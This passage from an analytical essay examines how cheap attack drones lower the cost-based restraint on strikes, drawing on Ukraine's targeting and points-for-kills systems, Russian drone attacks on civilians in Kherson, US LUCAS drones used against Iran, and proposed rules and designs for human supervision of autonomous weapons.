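Ukrainian units substitute for one another much as DARPA's planners had hoped. In what soldiers call "Uber targeting", a reconnaissance team marks a point on a digital map and another unit's drone attacks it, so the target can still be attacked if the first unit has no armed drone left. Mykhailo Fedorov, who ran the country's drone programme and later became defence minister, described the practice in The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025).

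The method also separates the person who found the target from the pilot who attacks it. Suppose a scout marks an armoured vehicle at the river, but an ambulance is there when the drone arrives. The pilot's camera gives some slack for stopping a mistaken strike, but only if the pilot judges the scene afresh instead of trusting the map.

Units can also replace one model of drone with another. They can order more than 800 products directly from manufacturers through Brave1 Market, a state website. Ukrinform's *DM Fedorov* reports that they can buy components and adapt drones themselves. Some orders reach the front in under two weeks, according to United24 Media. A unit whose drones stop working against a new Russian jammer therefore has other options, though a two-week delivery may be too slow during an attack.

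Spare drones provide only limited slack. United24 Media quotes Fedorov as saying in 2025 that units were hitting targets so quickly that Ukraine did "not have time to deliver new drones". Spares also don't help if they all use a jammed frequency. Pilots are scarcer than drones, and an army can't simply buy another trained crew when it loses one. They work in hiding places between 250 metres and three kilometres from the front. Michael Kofman, a military analyst, says in The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) that most of the fighting now consists of drone units trying to displace the other side's drone units.

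Some units also have little to fall back on besides drones. One battalion commander told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that drones made 90% of his unit's hits. In Perrow's terms, such a unit has plenty of spare equipment but few alternative methods. Specialists at RUSI have urged NATO countries to keep investing in artillery and aircraft because Russian defences against drones have become so strong.

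### Pilots who could see their victims

Ukrainian forces retook Kherson, on the right bank of the Dnipro river, in November 2022, and Russian forces have faced it from the opposite bank ever since. From mid-2024, Russian pilots attacked people there with small drones almost every day. *They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the United Nations' Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, documents attacks in the city and 16 other places along more than 100 kilometres of river. The commission interviewed 91 people and matched 124 videos to locations. It concluded that Russian forces had committed war crimes and that their murders of civilians were a crime against humanity. Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 dead and 1,405 injured by 10 March 2025.

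Most of the weapons were commercial quadcopters that dropped a small explosive and flew home. Human Rights Watch says in a podcast about the attacks that such a drone costs $200. These drones were therefore attritable rather than expendable.

The pilots could see whom they were attacking. Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) describes how a drone followed Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old mother of two, for nearly 300 metres as she cycled to an appointment. The drone's video shows her swerving for at least 13 seconds before the explosive lands beside her. She survived with injuries to her neck, leg and rib. Human Rights Watch documented at least 45 strikes that appeared to target civilians or civilian property deliberately. UN investigators found that some pilots waited for a car to stop and its passengers to open the doors before attacking.

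Those attacks are a serious problem for the argument that a cheap drone can wait before it fires. The pilots had a clear picture, were in no immediate danger from the people they watched, and risked only an inexpensive machine. Arkin expects a robot in similar conditions to identify its target more carefully, but the Russian pilots used the extra time to cause more harm. The law required them to cancel an attack once they could see that the target was civilian, so they had a hold-fire check and chose not to use it. The evidence indicates that commanders wanted these attacks, so they were not unintended engagements in the sense used here.

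That evidence includes the length of the campaign, the people and equipment it required, and the lack of any known attempt to stop it. Telegram channels linked to the units posted videos of the attacks and maps of a "red zone" in which they called every vehicle a legitimate target. One channel had 50,000 followers and was on an official Russian register. A later UN inquiry found similar attacks across more than 300 kilometres of front-line territory, according to Euromaidan Press' *Intention to kill*. The inquiry described them as part of a coordinated policy to drive civilians out, according to Washington Examiner's *UN report accuses Russia of crimes against humanity in Kherson drone strikes*. The population of Antonivka, a suburb of Kherson, fell from 4,570 to 2,300 between May and December 2024.

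The low price of drones helps explain the scale of the attacks. In mid-August 2024 the regional governor counted about 3,300 drone attacks over the previous thirty days, with seven people dead and 112 injured, or about one casualty for every 28 attacks. Even if the Russians had lost a $200 drone in every attack, they would have spent only $660,000. With $35,000 drones, the same number of attacks would have cost $115.5 million, and few armies would pay that to attack cyclists and minibuses.

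Price cannot explain why Russian drone attacks on civilians became systematic in July 2024. Both armies were already using the same Chinese quadcopters, but Russian units changed how they used them. The comparison with Ukraine is incomplete because the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine could not check Russia's accusations that Ukrainian forces had attacked civilians with drones in the same province. Russia did not cooperate with the commission.

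The videos also cannot show how often pilots held their fire. Russian channels chose what to publish, and a pilot who turned away from a cyclist would have had no reason to post the footage. The published attacks are still strong evidence of deliberate killing.

Kherson therefore shows that live video and a human pilot do not protect civilians when commanders want to terrorise them. It cannot show whether autonomous drones would do better or worse. Commanders could carry out the same policy with fewer pilots by using software that attacked anything moving in the red zone. Software that refused to attack ambulances might save lives, but only if the commanders left that rule switched on.

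### Points for confirmed hits

Ukraine introduced its Army of Drones Bonus system in August 2024. A unit uploads video of a successful strike, analysts in Kyiv check it, and the unit receives points to spend on Brave1 Market. The Lieber Institute's *Gamifying War* (2026) lists values that media reports had made public. A basic one-way drone costs 1.3 points, so each result also has a price in drones:

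| Confirmed result | Points | Basic drones the points would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Wounding a soldier | 8 | 6 |
| Killing a soldier | 12 | 9 |
| Wounding a drone operator | 15 | 11 |
| Damaging a tank | 20 | 15 |
| Killing a drone operator | 25 | 19 |
| Destroying a tank | 40 | 30 |
| Capturing a soldier with the help of a drone | 120 | 92 |

Officials change the point values often, and by May 2026 the current values were secret. Officials had earlier raised the reward for killing an infantry soldier from two points to six, and then to twelve. Bondarenko (2026) reports in *В пять раз больше мотивации* that in December 2026 units were due to receive five times as many points for shooting down one of Russia's new jet-powered drones as for an ordinary Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone.

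At the published values, a unit that flies only basic drones gains more than it spends if over about 11% of them kill a soldier (1.3 / 12 ≈ 0.11). The Independent quotes Fedorov as saying, "The more infantry you kill, the more drones you get to kill more infantry." The system sends spare drones to the units with the most hits, which may not be the units with the largest gaps in their defences, although the army also continues to supply drones centrally.

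A pilot can also expect to gain points by attacking in doubtful cases. Suppose a pilot sees a figure among trees, believes there is a 30% chance that it is an enemy soldier, and is certain that a strike would kill the person. The expected reward is 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 points, and the drone costs 1.3 points. The published values include no deduction for killing the wrong person, so a pilot who considered only points would strike even though the target is probably not an enemy soldier. The law, the pilot's orders and the pilot's conscience are all reasons not to strike.

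Low price strengthens this incentive but does not create it. Ukraine also awards points for artillery strikes, reconnaissance, supply runs and evacuations, so an army could run such a system with expensive weapons. A cheap drone makes the reward worth pursuing even when success is unlikely. The heavier Vampire drone costs 43 points, more than the reward for three kills, so a unit would be foolish to lose one for a slim chance of killing a single soldier. But a Vampire normally returns, so its price gives pilots a reason to protect the drone, not necessarily to take more care over whom they attack.

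Fedorov is confident that the incentives work. "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes," he says in BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. In September 2025, after the reward for infantry had doubled, drone teams in the competition killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers, twice as many as in October 2024. The figures do not show how much of the increase came from the points, because the number of drone units taking part had also grown from 95 in August to 400, and Russia was pulling back its vehicles and sending small groups on foot.

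Soldiers disagree about the effects of the points system. One told the BBC that units wasted time claiming each other's hits and attacked vehicles that were already out of action to collect more points. Others welcomed the system as a quick way to replace lost equipment. Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone regiment, told The Guardian that orders come before points, and that his pilots sometimes have to destroy low-scoring targets because the battle requires it. He considers discipline more important in a pilot than skill at video games. If he is right, whether the points are dangerous could depend on a regiment's discipline.

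Britain's military manual prohibits rewards for killing or wounding enemies, whether all of them or a particular class, but allows rewards for capturing them unharmed. Ukraine's points for killing enemy soldiers look close to what the manual forbids. Ronald Alcala, an American army lawyer who wrote the Lieber Institute analysis, notes that the major treaties contain no such prohibition. He concludes that the system appears lawful because it rewards attacks that the law already permits and does not invite soldiers to ignore an enemy's surrender, but he warns that rewards could affect how soldiers react when they are in doubt. But the videos that earn points could serve as evidence against a unit that breaks the law.

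*Ukraine-Krieg* (Felber, 2026) reports that Ukraine added cash bonuses for kills and captures in July 2026. Cash may affect behaviour more than points do because it goes to the soldier, while points are used to equip the unit. American soldiers' fear of having to pay for lost drones suggests that personal gains and losses matter in this way.

### Waiting for a surrender

The reward for captures encourages restraint. A capture earns as much as ten kills, so attempting one earns more on average whenever the chance of success exceeds 10%, even if the alternative is a certain kill. The incentive comes from a war aim, because Ukraine wants prisoners to exchange for its own, and cheap drones make the incentive easier to act on.

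*How to Surrender to a Drone* (Schneier, 2022) describes a video that Ukraine's army published for Russian soldiers who want to surrender. The soldiers should look at the drone, raise their arms and follow it to Ukrainian lines. If its battery runs low, it returns to base and they wait where they are until another drone arrives. Because a replacement is on the way, the operator does not have to choose between killing the soldiers and letting them go. The video does not show how often crews follow this procedure.

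President Zelensky described a larger case in April 2026, saying that ground robots and drones had taken a Russian position without infantry and that its defenders had surrendered. He gave no place or date, and The Washington Post could not confirm the account.

In another, more troubling case from that month, a Russian soldier in a field noticed an attack drone only when it was almost upon him. He threw his hands above his head and began to run, and the video ended. A second drone filmed his body. The Spartan Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard submitted both videos for points. The videos do not show whether he was trying to surrender or whether the pilot could still have turned away. Having more drones in reserve would not have given the pilot more time in those last seconds.

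The second drone might have helped if it had been filming earlier. Units must submit at least two videos to claim their points, which encourages them to keep another camera near the strike. Its footage proves the result, but an operator could also use the camera to look for raised hands before the attack. None of these accounts describes a pilot who broke off an attack after recognising a civilian. Such decisions may well be more common than the public record suggests, since a cancelled strike earns no points and gives nobody a reason to upload the video.

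### Software for the last stretch

Jamming gives both armies a reason to let software take over near the target. With terminal guidance, a pilot flies most of the way and software steers the final part, so the drone can arrive even if its radio link fails. Ukraine rewards units for using drones whose software recommends targets and controls the last moments of flight, Fedorov told The Guardian in 2025. A person's ability to stop such a drone shrinks in stages:

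1. Before launch, a commander can cancel the mission.
2. While the pilot is flying, the pilot can turn away.
3. When the pilot confirms the target, the software locks on to it. This is the last point at which a person can certainly prevent the strike.
4. After the lock, the pilot can still stop the strike if the link works and the designers have included an abort command.
5. If the link fails after the lock, nobody can stop it. Only a rule already in the software can.

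The Guardian's account does not specify whether the Ukrainian drones accept an abort command in the fourth stage. Even a short interval can matter. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds, long enough for a soldier to raise his hands or for an ambulance to pull up beside a tank. If the software also recommended the target, a pilot who accepts its recommendation too readily may lose the benefit of the third stage as well.

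Terminal guidance can be cheap, but it has to run on the drone. Davis found that most drones sent their pictures to a computer on the ground for analysis. One reason was that a top-end Nvidia processor would drain a small drone's battery in about ten seconds. Jamming the link cuts the drone off from that computer, which encourages designers to fit smaller chips on board.

Some drones resist jamming without autonomy by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which carries video and control signals in place of a radio link. As long as the cable holds, the pilot can change the drone's course until impact. A person's ability to stop a strike can therefore differ greatly between two drones of similar price, depending on how their designers deal with jamming.

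### LUCAS in the strikes on Iran

American forces first used LUCAS, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, in combat on 28 February 2026, during the first hours of Operation Epic Fury against Iran. Engineers modelled the drone on Iran's own Shahed. It costs $35,000, flies around 500 miles and carries up to 40 pounds, according to Defense News (2026). Good Morning America described the drones as "brand new". CENTCOM's *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025) had announced the US command's first squadron less than three months before the drones were used in combat. A crew first launched one from a Navy ship on 16 December 2025.

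Little is public about what the drones did. The command's statement, quoted by Task & Purpose, confirms that its task force used low-cost one-way drones for the first time. It does not say how many were launched or who approved the targets. It also mentions no mistakes, which does not show that there were none. SOFX (2026) reports that the drones attacked command centres of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, air defences, missile sites and military airfields, but these may be the targets of the whole operation, in which American forces also fired other weapons from air, land and sea.

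LUCAS drones can work as a swarm, according to DefenseScoop. In its statement, the command did not say whether they did so over Iran or whether an operator could recall one in flight. At an assumed 100 miles an hour, a drone would take five hours to fly its full range, and people and vehicles at a target airfield would move in that time.

The drones may also have had a purpose that depended less on hitting targets. Defence Industry Europe's *Historic first* describes their role as making defenders reveal their positions and use up interceptor missiles before costlier weapons arrive. A drone that Iran shot down would then have done part of its job. This gives the mission a lot of slack, since even the losses are useful. It may also weaken restraint, because a planner who expects most of the drones to be shot down may check their targets less carefully, even though each carries a live warhead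 that will come down somewhere.

The low price of the LUCAS drone does not explain why the United States attacked Iran. The president ordered the operation, and his forces used expensive weapons during the same hours. Price could still have affected the choice of targets, since a $2 million cruise missile costs as much as 57 LUCAS drones. Evidence of this would be targets that commanders attacked with LUCAS but would have spared if each shot had cost $2 million.

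## Rules and designs that could replace cost as a check on use

Commanders are sparing with $2 million cruise missiles even when no rule requires it. They have few of them, so a senior officer usually decides where each one goes, a large salvo needs a good reason, and somebody asks questions after a miss. When a drone costs $35,000, armed forces have to get the same caution from rules or from the drone's design.

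Cost was always a crude check. A high price discourages justified strikes as much as mistaken ones, and it did not save the two Black Hawks over northern Iraq. The measures below can be more selective, and they act on different decisions:

| Measure | Decision it protects | What it adds against a mistaken strike |
|---|---|---|
| One approval for a whole salvo | Launch | A look at the total risk, but no time once the drones are flying |
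| Limits on area, time and target type | Stopping, settled in advance | A software rule that works without a radio link |
| Self-neutralising | Stopping | A way to end the attack without an operator |
| Staggered launches | Stopping | Time |
| Different software across the fleet | Supervision | A warning when drones disagree |
| A cap on drones per supervisor | Supervision | Attention for each strike |
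| Records of launches and misses | The next launch | Nothing for the strike in progress |

### One approval for the whole salvo

Suppose the commander at the river approves forty drones one at a time, and each has a 1% chance of hitting the wrong object. Each approval looks safe. An officer who has to approve all forty together must consider the combined risk, which is a 33% chance of at least one wrong strike if the errors are independent, or a small chance of forty wrong strikes if the drones share a fault.

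The strength of this check depends on how specifically the target is described. If an officer could approve "any armour east of the river", one approval would replace forty decisions and check almost nothing. Directive 3000.09 distinguishes a selected formation from a whole class of targets. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of an international group of experts recorded the same distinction in September 2026. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers.

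Reaching a senior officer takes minutes, a delay that matters little before a planned attack but a great deal when tanks are already crossing. Commanders in a hurry could split the forty drones into eight groups of five to avoid needing approval, so the rule would have to count all launches in an area over an hour or so. An enemy could display a convincing column of decoys, wait for the officer to commit the salvo, and move the real tanks while the next request awaits approval.

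### Limits on area, time and target type

The *Rolling text*, a December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), contains the fullest list of such limits. It proposes restricting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements", keeping the weapons inside a defined perimeter, and using them only against military objects.

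The reason for limiting the area is that, as Scharre writes, a machine's hazard depends on its surroundings as well as its task. A driverless car on a closed track endangers fewer people than the same car on a crowded street.

Limiting search time also reduces wrong strikes. If software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 5,000 for a tank, a drone that searches for an hour, passes 600 civilian vehicles and finds no tank has about an 11% chance of attacking one of them. If a timer ends the search after fifteen minutes, the drone passes 150 and the chance falls to 3%. For forty such drones, the timer cuts the expected number of wrong strikes from 4.5 to 1.2 without any improvement in the software.

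Limits on where, when and what a drone may attack also let a tank escape by driving out of the area or hiding until the timer runs out. An enemy who learns where the boundary is will park outside it, and one who learns the list of permitted targets can mount guns on civilian lorries. Planners can make the limits harder to learn by changing them from one mission to the next. Spoofing is more dangerous, because a drone that accepts a false position can attack a village outside the boundary while its software registers the village as inside.

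Read literally, a restriction to military objects would also rule out autonomous attacks on soldiers. In a war like Ukraine's, where drones cause about a thousand casualties a day, this would hamper the armies more than any other limit. Pilots who choose each target themselves could still attack soldiers, so the armies would have to keep them.

### Self-neutralising drones

The same draft asks states to ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. This wording is loose enough that a designer could satisfy it with a self-destruct timer alone, in which case nobody could call off the drone before the timer ran out.

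The CCW's 1996 rules on mines are much more exact. No more than 10% of the anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. If 24 drones aborted and met only the 10% standard, two or three would lie in the fields with live warheads. With the backup, almost certainly none would. A drone would need a much shorter deadline than a mine, since farmers may walk across the field the next morning.

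An enemy can exploit a shutdown or self-destruct mechanism in different ways depending on what triggers it. If the trigger depends on the radio link, a jammer can set it off. An onboard timer keeps running under jamming, but an enemy can wait it out. A drone that only switches itself off may come down intact, and the enemy can then take it apart to learn what its software looks for. Blowing up the drone protects that information but endangers anyone underneath.

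### Staggered launches

Sending drones in waves is the only measure on the list that directly buys time. The gap between waves has to be longer than the operator needs to see what the last wave hit and stop the next one. It also helps the defenders. Suppose they can shoot down eight drones before they have to reload, and can reload between waves:

| Forty drones sent as | Drones that get through | Most wrong strikes before the first check |
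|---|---|---|
| One salvo | 32 | 32 |
| Two waves of 20 | 24 | 12 |
| Four waves of 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Eight waves of 5 | 0 | 0 |

Sending the drones in two waves gives up a quarter of the hits but reduces the worst case by more than half, which many commanders might accept. Sending them in eight waves achieves nothing. Against a target with no defences, all forty drones get through however the commander divides them, so staggering them only takes more time and loses surprise.

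The enemy can use that time. Tanks that survive the first wave will scatter before the second, and defenders could tow a burnt-out ambulance next to a wrecked tank to make the operator halt the attack. Staggering only the first use of new software would cause less delay. A unit that has updated its drones overnight could send five in the morning, study the results, and use full salvos from the afternoon. That would catch an obvious fault before it affected forty drones, but would probably miss one that appears on one mission in a hundred.

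### Different software across the fleet

Suppose the commander divides the thirty drones evenly among three programs instead of using one, and each program has a 1% chance per mission of a fault that sends all its drones to wrong targets. The average stays at 0.3 wrong strikes per mission. If the faults are independent, faulty missions become about three times as common, but nearly all cause ten wrong strikes instead of thirty. All three programs fail together on one mission in a million.

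That last condition is doubtful. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs for deciding whether to launch an interceptor missile, each written separately by different people from the same specification. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same cases far more often than chance would explain, because the programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Companies that train recognition software on the same pictures of tanks may well produce software that fails in the same ways.

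Mixed software is therefore probably more useful as an alarm. If two drones with different programs observe a vehicle and only one classifies it as a tank, both can hold fire until an operator has checked. An enemy who understood this could paint real tanks so that the programs disagree and the drones hold fire. The armed forces would also have to test and update three programs instead of one, and operators would have to learn how each one behaves. The benefit is that a trick that works against one program misdirects ten drones instead of thirty.

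### A cap on drones per supervisor

A cap should apply to strikes rather than drones, because checking targets takes far more attention than moving drones. If each operator could make at most five checks every four minutes, an attack with forty strikes would take eight operators four minutes, or one operator 32 minutes.

Like Directive 3000.09, the experts' draft sets no such number. It calls instead for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". On the last day of the September talks, Türkiye's delegate stated for the record that references to control should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use (United Nations).

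The cap would reduce military effect more than most of the other measures, since trained operators are scarcer than drones. It also gives an enemy more reason to target operators, because killing one of the eight takes five drones out of the attack unless a reserve operator is ready. Passing those drones to a colleague would break the cap. Decoys could also weaken the attack, without killing anyone, because operators would spend 30 seconds examining each inflatable tank. Commanders under that pressure will want to raise the limit, so someone outside the unit would probably have to set it.

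### Records in place of property investigations

The old property investigations treated a crash as lost equipment and made soldiers afraid to fly. A record of every launch and miss could preserve the scrutiny without penalizing soldiers. It cannot stop the strike it describes, but it gives the next commander a reason to hesitate when the last ten launches went badly.

In the Lieber Institute essay on swarms, Oktenli says a good record would show whether the sensors agreed, what probability the software assigned to its identification, which features it relied on, when each step happened, and whether the identification fluctuated before it settled. A record can show a human decision only if the design calls for one. Oktenli also wants lawyers to establish where a human makes a judgement in each operating mode, during the legal review that international law already requires of new weapons.

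A log that separates losses under fire from unexplained ones would help unit commanders spot new faults. If a fault brings down one drone a day while the enemy shoots down three, it would be hard to see in the total for a while, but the log would show ten unexplained crashes in ten days. The log should also record cancelled strikes. Ukraine's points system gives units a reason to upload hits, but nobody has a comparable reason to upload an attack that a pilot broke off on recognising a civilian.

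At ten minutes per record, the records from 10,000 drones a month would take about 55 hours of work a day, or seven full-time analysts. At 200,000 drones a month, they would take about 140 analysts, unless software sorts the routine cases. The log would have little effect on the fighting, but an enemy who stole it would have a list of what confuses the drones.

### What the Senate committee approved

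Several of these measures appear in the draft of the 2027 defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June 2026. As the Arms Control Association describes the text, autonomous weapons would have to let an operator supervise them and intervene or end the attack, and have a fail-safe that restores manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. A central repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, much like the log described above.

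The bill would also write the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons into law, so a secretary could no longer abolish it by revising a directive. The department's independent testing office would have to test the systems against enemies who adapt. The administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds in the same year, so it is unclear who would do the testing.

The provisions largely follow a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted them. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. None of the provisions the association describes sets a number of drones or mentions price. One operator with four hundred drones and a working abort button might comply, even if the operator had time to use the button for only eight of them.

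The provisions were still only a proposal in the autumn. On 6 October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to the armed services committees of both chambers about the bill (*Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). A committee's text can be dropped in the final negotiations between the House and Senate, as the House's price limits for attritable aircraft were in 2023. Those limits were a rare attempt to write cost into the law on drones, though for budgetary reasons.

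### What states agreed in Geneva

The December 2025 draft addresses numbers in two places but does not address cost. How far its limit on "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously" would cap mass depends largely on what counts as one system. The GGE on LAWS defined a system as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons" and other components. Thirty drones that share data could therefore count as one system with thirty engagements, while thirty unconnected drones would be thirty systems with one engagement each. A commander could avoid the limit by cutting the links between the drones, which might also remove the operator's means of stopping them.

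The other clause covered weapons that nobody could use lawfully, which states could keep only for training and countermeasures and only in "the minimum quantity necessary". The chair probably deleted it. On 3 September 2026 he announced that he had removed a much-disputed paragraph, and Austria regretted losing its language on manufacturing, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Switzerland warned that any further deletion could endanger the whole package.

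The next day, the United States and Russia forced more deletions, removing several safeguards, including a requirement that people review targets chosen by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation. Xinhua (2026), summarising the same investigation, adds a requirement that the weapons work predictably and reliably. Neither agency lists the limits on area, time and engagements among the deletions, but they may still have been removed. The group adopted its report, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still describes the text as a sufficient basis for a treaty.

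At the CCW's review conference in November, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that on the final night, at about two in the morning on 21 November, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both wordings, and they had been removed by half past three.

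States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The drafting will continue until 2028, and the experts are to recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that states serious about one will have to pursue it elsewhere. The conference didn't change the rules for a commander with forty drones. The general law of war still applies, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, but it doesn't limit how many drones one person may launch.

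### The objection that limits give up mass

Armed forces that bought drones for their numbers have reason to object to numerical limits. Sending forty drones in four waves of ten lets the defenders stop 32 of them, and a cap of five strikes per operator leaves most of a large fleet waiting. An enemy who accepts neither limit can attack with all its drones at once. The objection is justified against strong defences, and it explains why governments buying drones by the hundred thousand resist fixed numbers. It applies much less to boundaries, timers and records, which don't reduce the number of drones in the air.

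The usual reply is that a salvo nobody can stop also threatens the side that launched it. Scharre warns of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack friendly forces because of hacking, enemy manipulation, a software error or an unexpected interaction with their surroundings. At the river, forty drones that misidentified friendly vehicles as enemy armour could destroy most of a battalion's vehicles within minutes. A commander who fears this has to keep troops well away from the drones, so those troops cannot advance behind the attack. Limits that make the drones safe for nearby troops would let the commander use more of them.

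This reply supports some limits better than others. Commanders have a selfish reason to want a reliable abort command and a boundary along the river, since the boundary protects their own troops on the near bank. But it doesn't protect a village on the far bank, and commanders have less reason to want a second look at a lorry twenty kilometres behind enemy lines. The Russian commanders responsible for the attacks in Kherson would have had no reason to want one.
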